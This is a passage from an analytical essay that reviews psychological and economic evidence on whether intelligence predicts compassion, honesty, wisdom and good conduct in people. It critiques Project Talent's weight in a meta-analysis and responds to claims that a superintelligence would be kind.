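Kohlberg held, much as Socrates did, that "he who knows the good chooses the good". He also reported an experiment in which 15% of pupils who showed some principled reasoning cheated, compared with 55% of those at the conventional level and 70% at the preconventional level. The difference is large, but pupils who reason well may also find schoolwork easier and so have less need to cheat.

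In *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980), the psychologist Augusto Blasi reviewed the wider evidence on delinquency, honesty, altruism and conformity. He concluded that the studies as a whole seemed to support a link between moral reasoning and conduct, but that the support needed qualifying in each area. Darnell and colleagues, citing a later paper, report that moral reasoning accounted for only 10% of the variation in moral behaviour, which is a correlation of about 0.32. If that held among strangers paired at random, the one with the more advanced reasoning would behave better in about 60 of every 100 pairs.

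The DIT has a similar record. Rest and colleagues report a review that found a statistically significant link between DIT scores and 32 of 47 measures of helpful behaviour or good professional decisions. The link is therefore unlikely to be pure chance, but a count of significant results doesn't show how strong it is.

Rest thought that moral behaviour requires four things. A person has to notice that a situation raises a moral question, work out what is right, want to do it more than they want other things, and then persist. The DIT tests the second of these. When someone says nothing while a colleague is bullied, the failure is usually in one of the other three.

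Blasi proposed that the missing motivation comes from moral identity, the extent to which being a moral person is part of how someone sees themselves. In his account, people first decide whether acting is their responsibility. If they decide it is, and their moral identity is strong, failing to act feels like betraying themselves. This is plausible, and moral identity is associated with better conduct. However, *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior* (Hertz and Krettenauer, 2016) pooled earlier studies and found that moral identity predicts moral action no better than other psychological measures do. So turning from reasoning to identity has not closed the gap between judgement and action.

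### Care in the first years

Children start helping long before they can discuss the Heinz dilemma. In a 2006 experiment, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello had an adult struggle with simple tasks in front of 24 toddlers aged 18 months. He dropped a clothes peg and couldn't reach it, for example, or bumped into a cupboard door because his hands were full. Twenty-two of the toddlers helped at least once, though nobody asked them to or rewarded them. They seldom picked up a peg that he had thrown down on purpose, so they weren't just handing over any object on the floor.

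Children also begin to comfort others early. This is closer to compassion than handing someone a peg, because the other person is suffering. Carolyn Zahn-Waxler and colleagues trained mothers to record how their children responded to other people's distress, and found that during their second year many children began to pat, hug or bring things to someone who was upset. Some of the children may only have wanted the crying to stop. Mothers may also remember their children as kinder than they were, although researchers who visited the homes saw similar behaviour.

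Claims about younger babies are less secure. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed infants aged six and ten months a puppet-like shape that helped another shape up a hill and one that pushed it down. Nearly all the infants then reached for the helper. This led to much talk of an inborn moral sense. In a study published in 2024, 37 laboratories repeated the experiment together, and infants chose the helper about 49% of the time, as expected if they had no preference.

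The evidence on toddlers shows that people can begin to care without sophisticated reasoning, and greater understanding then makes their care more useful. The psychologist Martin Hoffman described a one-year-old who saw a friend crying and fetched his own mother to comfort the friend, although the friend's mother was also in the room. An older child would have enough cognitive empathy to fetch the friend's mother instead, but the one-year-old already wanted to help.

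How much that wish grows seems to depend partly on other people. In a small 1989 study, Roberta Kestenbaum and colleagues found that preschool children who had been securely attached to their mothers as babies, meaning that they trusted their mothers to comfort them, responded more kindly to upset classmates. Hoffman found that children tended to be more considerate when their parents explained how a misdeed had hurt someone than when their parents relied on threats or force. Neither finding proves that parenting caused the difference, because children also inherit their parents' genes, and an easy-going child is easier to reason with.

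Better evidence supports Piaget's expectation that peers can improve moral reasoning. In 1992, Ann Kruger published an experiment in which girls aged about eight discussed dilemmas with either a friend or their mother. The girls who talked with a friend made more progress afterwards, even though the mothers must have been better reasoners than the friends. Kruger didn't measure whether either group became kinder.

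### Moral knowledge without concern

Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by callousness, lack of remorse, manipulation and impulsive behaviour. Psychopaths may be real examples of the amoralist, a person who knows that an act is wrong and doesn't care, but only if they know that their acts are wrong.

In a 1995 study, James Blair asked ten psychopathic inmates and ten other inmates about acts that hurt people and acts that only broke a rule, such as talking in class. Most people think that hitting a child would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking would then be fine. The psychopathic inmates didn't make this distinction, which suggested that they lacked a basic part of moral understanding. Surprisingly, they erred by being too strict and treated rule-breaking as wrong even when the teacher allowed it, perhaps because they were trying to impress the researchers.

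In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl published the results of a test designed so that offenders could not do well by condemning every act. They gave 109 offenders a list of acts, told them how many of these most people consider wrong even without a rule against them, and asked them to pick those acts out. Offenders with higher overall psychopathy scores did no worse than the others, and those with higher IQs did better.

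This is the pattern one would expect if intelligence helps people know what others regard as wrong, whether or not they care about it. However, some individual features of psychopathy did predict performance, and Aharoni and colleagues concluded only that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't tell what is morally wrong. Internalists, who think that sincere moral judgement always brings some motivation, could reply that the offenders were merely reporting other people's opinions. But sincere judgement and such reporting are very hard to tell apart from the outside, so this reply doesn't help someone who hopes that a good grasp of morality will make an agent safe.

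Studies of the general public also suggest that the main deficit is in sharing feelings. *Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025) combined 14 studies of empathy and personality, covering 5,328 participants who were not patients. People with more psychopathic traits reported less affective empathy, meaning they were less inclined to feel what others feel (r = -0.35). The evidence on cognitive empathy is less consistent. Several clinical studies cited in the paper found it intact in psychopathy, while a recent meta-analysis found deficits in both kinds of empathy. The charming manipulator who reads everyone perfectly is therefore probably not typical, but even uncommon cases would show that a person can understand others' feelings without caring about them.

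### Are highly gifted children more compassionate?

Thompson begins his case for kind superintelligence with gifted children, and relies on four researchers. The first, the Stanford psychologist Lewis Terman, provides the best evidence. In the 1920s Terman began to follow about 1,500 bright children, mostly Californian. Thompson reports that on tests of "trustworthiness" and "moral stability" the average nine-year-old among them scored at the level of an ordinary fourteen-year-old. Terman's team gave the same tests to a comparison group, and some of the tests recorded whether children exaggerated their knowledge or cheated when they had the chance. Those tests provide real evidence about honesty, though a clever child may be quicker to suspect a trap.

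The way Terman selected children probably made the gap look bigger than it was. He relied heavily on teachers to nominate their brightest pupils before he tested them, and teachers are more likely to think of a polite, hard-working girl than an equally clever child who misbehaves. Many of the children also came from professional families, so their low crime rates as adults should be compared with those of other people from comfortable homes. The character tests measured honesty and wholesome attitudes more than concern for people who are suffering.

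Leta Hollingworth's 1942 book describes her study of twelve children with IQs above 180. Thompson says Hollingworth found exceptionally intelligent children unusually compassionate and truthful, but she had no comparison group. She also warned in the book that such children may fall into habits of extreme trickery because they find it so easy to outwit the people around them.

Linda Silverman describes gifted children who defend classmates from teasing, worry about world hunger and rescue injured animals. She runs a centre in Denver that assesses gifted children, and much of her information comes from the parents who bring them. These parents already believe their child is special, and few are likely to mention times when the child was cruel. Many children of ordinary intelligence also rescue injured animals, but psychologists don't record it as a sign of their intelligence. To know whether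 gifted children behave this way more often, researchers would have to ask the same questions about a representative group of children.

Thompson's fourth researcher, Miraca Gross, gave the DIT to some of the exceptionally gifted Australian children she studied. Thompson lists two of them, with IQs of 170 and 163, who scored 50 and 48. The average was 28.7 for high school pupils and 44.1 for university students. These scores are remarkable for children, but they fit what Sanders and colleagues found in larger groups, where verbal ability seemed to explain the advantage. In 1993 Darcia Narvaez, who later worked with Rest on the test's theory, found that pupils needed high academic ability to get unusually high DIT scores, but that many able pupils didn't get them. This resembles Kohlberg's view that reasoning ability is necessary but not sufficient.

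Controlled research supports the claim that gifted children reason well about moral dilemmas. Terman's tests suggest they may also be somewhat more honest. The claim that they are unusually compassionate rests mainly on case studies and the impressions of adults who know and like them.

### The moral Flynn effect

Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it. Over the same period, many of those countries outlawed racial discrimination, stopped imprisoning gay men and began to treat wife-beating as a serious crime. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker suggests that the two trends are connected in a "moral Flynn effect".

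His explanation starts from the fact that scores rose most on tests of abstract reasoning, such as finding the rule behind a series of shapes. People who are used to thinking abstractly, he argues, find it easier to set aside their own position and see things from someone else's. He combines this with Singer's escalator of reason. Flynn told a story that shows how this might work, because it is hard to persuade someone with a hypothetical case if they won't consider it. He and his brother asked their father, who was born in 1885, how he would feel if he woke up black. Their father said it was the stupidest question he had ever heard and asked whether they knew anyone whose skin had turned black.

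However, I.Q. scores and moral attitudes could have improved together because of other changes. Schooling lasted longer, families became smaller and richer, and people met, or saw on television, many more kinds of people than their grandparents had. Any of these changes might have raised test scores, tolerance or both.

The timing doesn't fit very well either. Pinker's book shows that murder rates in Western Europe fell steeply for centuries before intelligence tests existed, and he credits stronger states and trade with much of that decline. The two world wars and the Holocaust were in the twentieth century, and Germany was among the best-educated countries in the world. More recently, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found that scores had been falling among Norwegian men born after the mid-1970s. Norwegian morals have not obviously collapsed. A defender of Pinker could be right that the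 fall is small and that attitudes take a long time to follow, but this defence makes the theory harder to test.

Few researchers have measured moral reasoning or empathy in the same way over several decades, and those who have did not find a steady rise. Stephen Thoma and Muriel Bebeau reported in 2008 that American students' scores on the DIT, a test of moral reasoning, had declined over about twenty years. Sara Konrath and colleagues found that American students rated themselves as less empathic in 2009 than in 1979, although a later update found that empathy had since recovered. Students don't represent the whole population, and more young people went to college over these years, which could have lowered the averages.

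The meaning of the rising test scores is also in some doubt. Flynn thought scores had risen because modern schooling and work taught people to classify things and take hypothetical questions seriously, not because his great-grandparents' generation had been mentally disabled, as a literal reading of the trend would imply. If he was right, the moral Flynn effect would be evidence for the benefits of a particular habit of thought more than of intelligence in general. The benefit would also be uneven, since people in rich countries now express far more concern about cruelty to animals than their great-grandparents did, yet eat meat from factory farms, which didn't exist then.

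## Correlations between intelligence, compassion and wisdom in people

Comparing people who live at the same time avoids having to account for a century of social change. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike expected that virtues and social skills would tend to go with mental ability, as *Relationships between Personality and Cognitive Ability* recounts. Psychologists have since given intelligence tests and personality questionnaires to millions of people, so there is plenty of data on whether he was right.

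### A headline figure and the sample behind it

The biggest collection of results is in *Of Anchors & Sails* (2023), a book by the psychologists Kevin Stanek and Deniz Ones that draws on more than two million people in over 50 countries. From meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies, they report a correlation of 0.26 between compassion and general mental ability. They treat 0.20 as a medium effect and 0.30 as a large one. If the correlation is sound, it is some of the best evidence for the hopeful claim that intelligence brings compassion.

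Stanek and Ones corrected this figure for measurement error. People answer the same questionnaire a little differently from week to week, and this random noise weakens any correlation. To estimate the correlation without noise, researchers divide the observed one by √(a × b), where a and b are the reliabilities of the two measures and a reliability of 1 means no noise. Here, dividing the observed correlation of 0.21 by about 0.81 gives 0.26. This is a reasonable way to correct for random errors, but it doesn't remove systematic ones. If clever people exaggerate their kindness more than others do, the correction makes the resulting false correlation larger.

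A more serious problem is that the correlation with compassion apparently comes entirely from Project Talent, a single American study of high school students. The book's appendix of full results, *Intelligence-Personality Relations* (2023), lists 17 samples with 357,568 people for the compassion figure, and Project Talent supplied about 99% of those people. A second appendix, *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent* (2023), leaves that study out. In the remaining 16 samples, with 3,021 people, the correlation drops to -0.01.

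This happened because meta-analyses typically weight studies according to their size, as *The Search for Personality–Intelligence Relations* explains. This usually makes sense, since chance affects large studies less, but here the other 16 samples had little effect on the average. Even if they had averaged -0.5, a strong link between intelligence and callousness, the observed average would have dropped by only about 0.004. The 90% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.27 around the corrected figure isn't much reassurance either, because it doesn't account for any flaw in how Project Talent measured compassion.

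To their credit, Stanek and Ones published the second set of results and noted there that leaving out Project Talent weakened some correlations. But in the main chapters they still rely on the 0.26 correlation, and suggest that compassion may lead people to acquire knowledge by a "humanitarian" route. Without Project Talent, there is no correlation between compassion and general mental ability for this theory to explain.

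Project Talent covered about 5% of American high school students and was meant to be representative, whereas many personality studies use university students, who differ less in intelligence than the general public. A narrower spread of scores shrinks correlations, but not by enough to justify a figure in which Project Talent outweighs the other studies. If the true correlation were 0.26 and the students had only 70% of the normal spread in intelligence, researchers would still find a correlation of about 0.19.

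Stanek and Ones also report results for fluid ability, which is skill at solving new problems that don't depend on learned knowledge. Its correlation with compassion is -0.07, based on 41,967 people in 42 samples, none of them from Project Talent. So the problem isn't just a shortage of people from outside Project Talent.

### What Project Talent measured

In 1960 Project Talent gave American high school students 150 statements about themselves and asked how well each one described them. Pozzebon, Damian and colleagues (2013) describe the scoring in *Establishing the validity and reliability of the Project Talent Personality Inventory*. Students chose from five answers, ranging from "extremely well" to "not very well". For most statements, the project scored the top two answers as 1 and the others as 0, then added up the scores to give ten scales, including Calmness, Leadership and Tidiness.

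The "compassion" scale was almost certainly the one called Social Sensitivity. When Stanek and Ones remove Project Talent from their tables for general mental ability, the results change for exactly ten traits, and each has an obvious match among Project Talent's ten scales. One of the Social Sensitivity statements is "I don't like to see someone's feelings hurt." Agreeing with it shows some concern for others, or at least a wish to appear concerned, but the statement doesn't mention helping anyone.

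Pozzebon and colleagues gave the old questionnaire to 3,934 adults in 2011, along with some modern ones. Social Sensitivity correlated at 0.72 with a modern scale of altruism, so it does measure how kind people say they are. However, it also correlated at 0.53 with people's belief in their own competence, slightly more than the 0.50 for sympathy. Its correlations with the scales for calmness, maturity and cultural refinement were all above 0.6. People with a high opinion of themselves would score high on all of these scales, whether or not they were kind.

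The brighter students in Project Talent seem to have thought well of themselves. Including the Project Talent data raises the correlation between general mental ability and orderliness from -0.03 to 0.17, industriousness from 0.13 to 0.32, and enjoying art and other experiences from 0.03 to 0.22. Something besides their actual personalities probably affected the brighter students' answers across the board, although clever teenagers in 1960 may really have been tidier, more hard-working, more cultured and kinder than their classmates. Teachers had probably praised them for years, and they may have been quicker to see which answers adults would approve of. Some weak readers must also have guessed, which would have lowered their scores on any scale where most students described themselves favourably.

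Brighter students also described themselves as slightly *less* cautious, which doesn't fit very well with the idea that they simply chose whatever sounded best. Their age may matter too, since compassion might be linked to intelligence in teenagers but not in adults. Project Talent's self-ratings can't settle either question. They show only that brighter American teenagers in 1960 described themselves as more considerate. Showing that they were more considerate would take reports from classmates or records of what the students did.

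### Trust, honesty and manipulation

Traits related to compassion have correlations close to zero with general mental ability, which suggests that more intelligent people aren't more compassionate. For agreeableness, the broad tendency to be kind and cooperative, the correlation is -0.01 in a set of 329,621 people that doesn't include Project Talent. The figures for tender-mindedness (-0.05), nurturance (0.02) and warmth (0.01) are similarly small.

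The correlations vary somewhat with the choice of intelligence test. The table shows Stanek and Ones's corrected correlations, excluding data from Project Talent. Induction is the part of fluid ability that people use to find the rule behind a set of examples.

| Trait | General mental ability | Fluid ability | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | -0.01 | -0.04 | -0.02 |
| Compassion | -0.01 | -0.07 | -0.05 |
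| Trust in others | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Non-manipulativeness | -0.02 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Only trust in others correlates positively with all three measures that might be useful. But trusting people isn't the same as being trustworthy. More intelligent people may be better at choosing whom to trust, or may live in places where strangers seldom cheat them.

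The last two rows appear to conflict. Machiavellianism is a cynical willingness to manipulate others, so it should be roughly the opposite of non-manipulativeness, yet people who do well on fluid ability and induction score slightly higher on both. The studies behind the two rows used different questionnaires and different participants, and the Machiavellianism figures rest on weak evidence. The 0.20 comes from three samples totalling 1,070 people. The 0.13 comes from four samples totalling 72,153 people, but one large study may well dominate that average too. Any doubts about the 0.26 for compassion apply equally to these figures.

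In a 2013 meta-analysis, Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues tested two popular theories about how intelligence relates to the "dark triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, and found support for neither. According to the "evil genius" theory, clever people are drawn to manipulation because they are good at it. The rival theory is that less intelligent people turn to manipulation to make up for what they can't achieve by ability. The result is mildly reassuring for anyone who worries that intelligence corrupts people. But O'Boyle and colleagues also didn't find that these traits were rarer in more intelligent people, as they should be if intelligence made people good.

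Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues, in *Personality and Intelligence* (2022), provide a useful check on all these figures. Their meta-analysis covers 272 samples with 162,636 people, and includes only studies that used one of four well-known personality questionnaires. Project Talent's isn't among them. Their method also stops a single huge study from dominating the average so easily. These are the observed correlations with intelligence, without the correction for noise:

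| Questionnaire | Trait | Correlation | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five Aspect Scales | Compassion | 0.10 | 3,044 |
| Big Five Inventory–2 | Compassion | 0.01 | 1,477 |
| NEO | Altruism | -0.07 | 28,635 |
| NEO | Tender-mindedness | -0.05 | 28,635 |
| HEXACO | Honesty–humility | 0.02 | 32,165 |
| HEXACO | Fairness | 0.01 | 29,846 |

The first row gives the strongest support for the claim that more intelligent people are more compassionate, and it may reflect a small real link. But in the largest samples, intelligence correlates slightly negatively with altruism and tender-mindedness, so the overall correlation seems most likely to be near zero.

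The fairness scale is particularly relevant to trustworthiness because it includes questions such as whether people would be tempted to use counterfeit money if they were sure they could get away with it. More intelligent people gave almost exactly the same answers as everyone else.

Correlations like these could miss a case where compassion increased only among the very intelligent. Anglim and colleagues also looked for curved relations and found minimal evidence of them. Studies comparing gifted people with others agree with this. According to *Is There a "Gifted Personality"?*, only two of the five main personality traits have systematic links with giftedness, and agreeableness isn't one of them. Gifted people tend to be more open to new ideas and experiences and less prone to negative emotions.

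Results from individual studies vary much more than the averages. Colom and Shih Ma (2024), in *Cognitive Ability, Personality, and Psychopathology*, tested 299 Spanish university students and found a correlation of -0.24 between general ability and agreeableness. Someone could quote this to argue that clever people are unpleasant, just as an optimist could quote the 0.26, but it is one small study, and most of the students were women of about 18.

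### The trouble with asking people about themselves

Nearly all of this evidence consists of people's descriptions of themselves, which may be wrong. Anglim and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people's ratings of their own intelligence correlated at only about 0.33 with their test scores. There is little reason to expect people to judge their own compassion better, since most have had years of school marks as a guide to their intelligence but none for compassion.

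People may also lie, especially when their answers have consequences. About two-thirds of the people behind the honesty–humility figure came from a single set of Australian job applicants, who had an obvious reason to claim they would never cheat. A dishonest applicant clever enough to see what the questions are testing can score very well on honesty.

These errors don't all bias the results in the same direction. If intelligent people know themselves better, they might admit to faults that other people overlook in themselves. They may also compare themselves with unusually considerate friends and rate themselves lower as a result. The questionnaires could therefore understate a real link as easily as they could show a false one. Near-zero correlations on them don't prove that intelligence and kindness are unrelated, but anyone who claims a strong link needs other evidence.

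Psychologists can avoid some of these problems when they study cognitive empathy, because they can set a test with right and wrong answers. In the best-known one, Reading the Mind in the Eyes, people look at photographs of pairs of eyes and choose which of four words best describes what each person is thinking or feeling. Crystal Baker and colleagues (2014) combined studies comparing scores on this test with intelligence and found a correlation of about 0.24. Katja Schlegel and colleagues (2020) did the same for tests of emotion recognition and found about 0.19. Part of the link may come from vocabulary, since it is hard to pick "aghast" correctly without knowing what it means. Still, intelligence probably helps people a little in working out what others feel.

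Self-report questionnaires are a poor way to measure cognitive empathy. Brett Murphy and Scott Lilienfeld reported in 2019 that people's ratings of their own cognitive empathy accounted for only about 1% of the variation in their scores on tests of it, a correlation of roughly 0.1.

Intelligence has a modest link with understanding other people's feelings and little or no link with caring about them, at least as people report it. We would expect this if understanding is a mental skill and caring mostly is not.

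### Wisdom by self-report and by performance

Wisdom might seem more likely to correlate with intelligence, because it partly consists of good thinking. The simplest way to measure it is with a questionnaire. On Monika Ardelt's Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale, for example, people report whether they want to understand life deeply, can see things from other points of view, and feel sympathy for others. But a pompous person with no doubts about his wisdom may rate himself higher than a wise person who is well aware of how little she understands.

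In the 1980s and 1990s Paul Baltes and colleagues in Berlin developed a method that relies on performance instead. They gave people a problem, such as a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married right away, and asked them to think aloud about what she should consider and do. Trained judges then rated the answers for knowledge about life and how to handle its problems, attention to people's circumstances, tolerance of different values, and awareness of uncertainty. They would give a low rating to someone who simply said that 15 is far too young, and a higher one to someone who asked whether the girl was terminally ill or lived in a culture where early marriage was normal.

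In *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research* (2022), Mengxi Dong, Nic Weststrate and Marc Fournier combined the results of each kind of study separately. More intelligent people tended to do somewhat better when judges rated their answers, but intelligence had little or no relation to how wise people said they were. Since Ardelt's scale counts sympathy as part of wisdom, the result for self-reports fits with the near-zero correlations for compassion.

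The correlation between intelligence and rated wisdom is probably real, but it's hard to know how much of it reflects wisdom itself. Judges rate what people say, and intelligent people tend to be more articulate and to think of more possibilities. An old farmer who gives excellent advice in few words might get a poor rating. In 1997 Ursula Staudinger, David Lopez and Baltes reported that intelligence added very little to their predictions of people's ratings once they had accounted for personality, creativity, thinking style and experience. This suggests that raw mental ability is a small part of what the judges were rewarding.

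Igor Grossmann and Ethan Kross found in 2014 that people reasoned more wisely about a friend whose partner had cheated than about the same problem in their own relationship. They named this "Solomon's paradox", after the biblical king who was famous for judging other people's problems well but managed his own life badly. The Berlin method asks about other people's problems, such as an imaginary girl's, so it measures how wise people are when they have nothing at stake and doesn't show how they run their own lives.

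### How strong a reliable link would have to be

Even if the 0.26 for compassion were correct, it would be far from showing that intelligent people are *reliably* more compassionate. Comparing two random strangers shows why.

If intelligence and compassion jointly follow a bell curve (a bivariate normal distribution) with correlation r, the probability that the brighter of two randomly chosen people is also the more compassionate is 0.5 + arcsin(r)/π, with the angle in radians. To see why, let x be the difference between the two people in intelligence, and let e be the part of their difference in compassion that is unrelated to intelligence, both in standard units. Their difference in compassion is then rx + √(1 - r²)e. On a graph of x against e, the point for the pair is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The brighter person is also the more compassionate in a share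 (90° + arcsin r)/180° of those directions. This share is half when r is 0 and approaches 1 as r approaches 1. For r = 0.26, arcsin r is about 15°, which gives 105/180, or 58%.

| Correlation | How often the brighter person is the more compassionate |
|---|---|
| -0.01 | 49.7% |
| 0.10 | 53% |
| 0.26 | 58% |
| 0.71 | 75% |
| 0.95 | 90% |

A coin toss would be right half the time, so knowing who was more intelligent would add about eight correct guesses in every hundred. Guessing correctly nine times in ten would require a correlation of about 0.95, roughly the correlation between people's scores when they take the same good IQ test twice. No personality trait correlates nearly that strongly with intelligence.

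Even a large difference in IQ is only a modest guide to which of two people is more compassionate. With a correlation of 0.26, someone with an IQ of 130 would be more compassionate than someone with an IQ of 100 about 65% of the time. If the first person's IQ were 145, the figure would be 72%. An employer who hired the brightest of 100 applicants would still have about a one in four chance of getting someone less compassionate than average.

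These calculations apply only within the human range, so they don't show what to expect from a mind far outside it. The people in these samples were nearly all adults or teenagers. Almost all had the normal human capacity for sympathy, and someone had looked after them as babies. The correlations describe how people who share this background differ from one another. They can't show whether compassion requires some minimum of intelligence, since practically everyone in the studies would already have that minimum, or what intelligence would do in a mind without that capacity or upbringing.

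## Experiments and records of how intelligent people behave

Questionnaires record only what people say about themselves. To study behavior, economists pay people to play games in which they can help or cheat a stranger, and criminologists compare test scores with court records.

### When cooperation pays

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so two selfish players will both defect and get 1 point each.

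Selfish players may do better if they expect to meet again. Suppose that after every round there is a chance δ of another round with the same partner. The partner cooperates until the other player defects, and then defects for the rest of the game. A player who always cooperates with this partner can expect to earn

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A player who defects from the start gets 5 points once and 1 point in every later round:

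5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

If δ is the chance of another round, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. With at least an even chance of another round, even a player who cares nothing for the partner should cooperate, provided the partner notices defections and can retaliate.

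Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested whether intelligent people are better at this kind of cooperation. They gave students at the University of Warwick a reasoning test, and two days later put high scorers and low scorers in separate sessions without telling them why. The students played a series of games for 45 minutes, each with a new anonymous partner. After each round, the game had a 0.75 chance of continuing. Players earned 48 each if both cooperated and 25 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the partner earned 12.

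At first, the two groups cooperated about equally often. Over the session, cooperation rose to between 80% and 90% among the high scorers but stayed at about 40% among the low scorers. Much of the gap came from what players did after a round in which both had cooperated. Low scorers were more likely to defect next, which immediately gained them 2 points but usually lost them far more later. Proto and colleagues compare this to "goal neglect", in which people can state a rule but fail to follow it.

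The high scorers don't seem to have cooperated out of greater kindness. When Proto and colleagues later asked the players whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice, the two groups gave similar answers. In other sessions, where the chance of another round was only 0.5, cooperation was low in both groups, except in one session of high scorers in which it rose.

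With these payoffs, the threshold from the formula is only (50 − 48)/(50 − 25) = 0.08, so cooperation could still have been worthwhile, but it had become riskier. Suppose every partner either always defects or cooperates until the other player defects. At a 0.75 chance of another round, cooperating until the other player defects earns more than always defecting if at least 16% of partners do the same. At a 0.5 chance, at least 38% must. The high scorers cooperated at 0.75 but mostly stopped at 0.5, where cooperating was riskier.

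Proto and colleagues also grouped some players by their agreeableness scores. The more agreeable groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round, before anyone knew how their partners would behave, but most of this advantage later disappeared. Intelligence had no effect in the first round but a large one after the players had gained experience. This suggests that intelligence mainly helped people learn which choices earned them more.

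Self-interested cooperation can still benefit other people. When high and low scorers played together, the low scorers cooperated more than when they played only with each other. The two groups' earnings had converged by the end, so the high scorers don't appear to have exploited them. However, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that revealing the players' intelligence reduced cooperation, because more intelligent players put less trust in partners who were less intelligent. In one version of another game, where the players had to coordinate but preferred different outcomes, the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they liked best.

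Jones (2008), in *Are smarter groups more cooperative*, pooled repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments from American universities. Students cooperated 5–8% more often for every 100-point increase in their university's average score on the SAT, an admissions test that correlates strongly with intelligence. Jones wrote on the economics website Econlib that he also recorded whether each university was private and whether the students played for cash. But he compared universities, not individual students, and universities with high SAT scores differ from others in many ways. Their students may come from richer families, for example, or be more used to strangers treating them well. The Warwick experiment is better evidence because it compared students at the same university.

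### When there is no later reward

Having people play a game only once removes the incentive to build a good relationship. In 2009, Stephen Burks and colleagues published a study of about a thousand trainee truck drivers in the United States. One trainee could send money to another, who then decided how much to send back. Proto and colleagues report that trainees with higher IQs sent more when they went first. When they went second, they returned more to partners who had been generous and less to those who hadn't.

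Jones finds the first result surprising, since a clever first player should realise that the second has no selfish reason to be kind. But most people return a favour, so sending money may just show good judgement about other people. Returning it is closer to trustworthiness, because the second player could have kept everything. This is evidence for a link with intelligence, though the more intelligent trainees were fair only to people who had treated them well.

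The dictator game is a purer test of generosity. One person receives some money and decides how much to give a stranger, who has no say. In 2013, Chia-Ching Chen and colleagues reported that American students with higher SAT mathematics scores gave more in this game, but those with higher grades gave less. Intelligence should help with both mathematics tests and grades, so it's hard to draw a general conclusion from this study.

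In 2015, Brice Corgnet and colleagues published two studies using a short test of whether people stop to check an answer that seems obviously right but is wrong. People who did well on the test were more likely to help someone else when doing so took little or no sacrifice. In one of the two studies, however, they were less likely to make a large sacrifice.

In a 2014 paper, Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues reported that 31 of 446 residents of fairly wealthy Tokyo suburbs kept all the money in every one of several games. These people tended to have high IQs and to think carefully before deciding. Another 39 were almost as selfish but seemed to act on impulse. The study suggests that intelligence can make a selfish person more consistently selfish. It doesn't show that intelligent people are usually selfish, since only about 7% of the residents were in the first group.

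Experiments on honesty are most useful when nobody can catch an individual liar. Bradley Ruffle and Yossef Tobol had 427 Israeli soldiers roll a die in private and report the result. Each point they reported let them leave the base half an hour earlier that Thursday. Honest reports should average about 3.5, so a group with a much higher average must include some liars. In their 2017 paper, they reported that soldiers with higher army entrance scores were more honest on average. They found the same pattern among 156 civilians playing for cash, using two measures of mental ability.

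This is some of the best evidence that intelligent people are more trustworthy, because people could benefit from lying and nobody would have known. But there are other possible explanations. Soldiers with high entrance scores may get more interesting jobs and be less desperate to leave the base, although this wouldn't explain the result for civilians. A clever liar may also report a 5 because a 6 looks suspicious, and so seem slightly more honest than a liar who reports a 6.

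In a 2015 paper, Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues reported an experiment with three-year-olds who couldn't deceive an opponent in a hiding game, even though they would have won a treat by doing so. The researchers taught some of the children that people can have false beliefs, and taught others about physical objects. The children who learned about beliefs started to deceive consistently, and still did so more than a month later. The other children lied much less.

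This was a true experiment, because the researchers improved one mental skill and observed the effect. Learning how other minds work made the children better at lying without giving them a reason not to. However, the children were very young, and misleading an opponent in a hiding game is hardly a moral failing. The adults in Ruffle and Tobol's study already knew how to lie, so the results show how willing people of different abilities were to do it. Adults who score well on tests may be somewhat less willing, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence on repeated games.

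### Crime

Until recently, nearly every young man in Sweden had to take an intelligence test for military service. *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012) matched the scores of 700,514 men born between 1961 and 1975 with their criminal convictions up to 2009. Among the brothers and half-brothers in this group, those with a violent conviction had scored about 0.7 standard deviations (roughly 10 IQ points) lower than the others.

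Among full brothers, 6.6% had a violent conviction. The model that Frisell and colleagues fitted to their data implies a rate of about 11% for those with an IQ of 85, 5% for those with an IQ of 100 and 2% for those with an IQ of 115. This is a large difference, but about nine in ten of the men with an IQ of 85 had no violent conviction.

Some of the difference may come from the homes the men grew up in. Adjusting for family income, single motherhood and the size of the town barely changed the link with intelligence, whose coefficient went from −0.19 to −0.18. But these are crude measures of a childhood. Brothers who grow up together also share their parents' habits, neighbourhood and many other things that no census records, so Frisell and colleagues compared men with their own brothers:

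| Comparison | Coefficient for intelligence |
|---|---|
| Unrelated men | about −0.19 |
| Half-brothers raised apart | −0.16 |
| Half-brothers raised together | −0.13 |
| Full brothers raised together | −0.10 |

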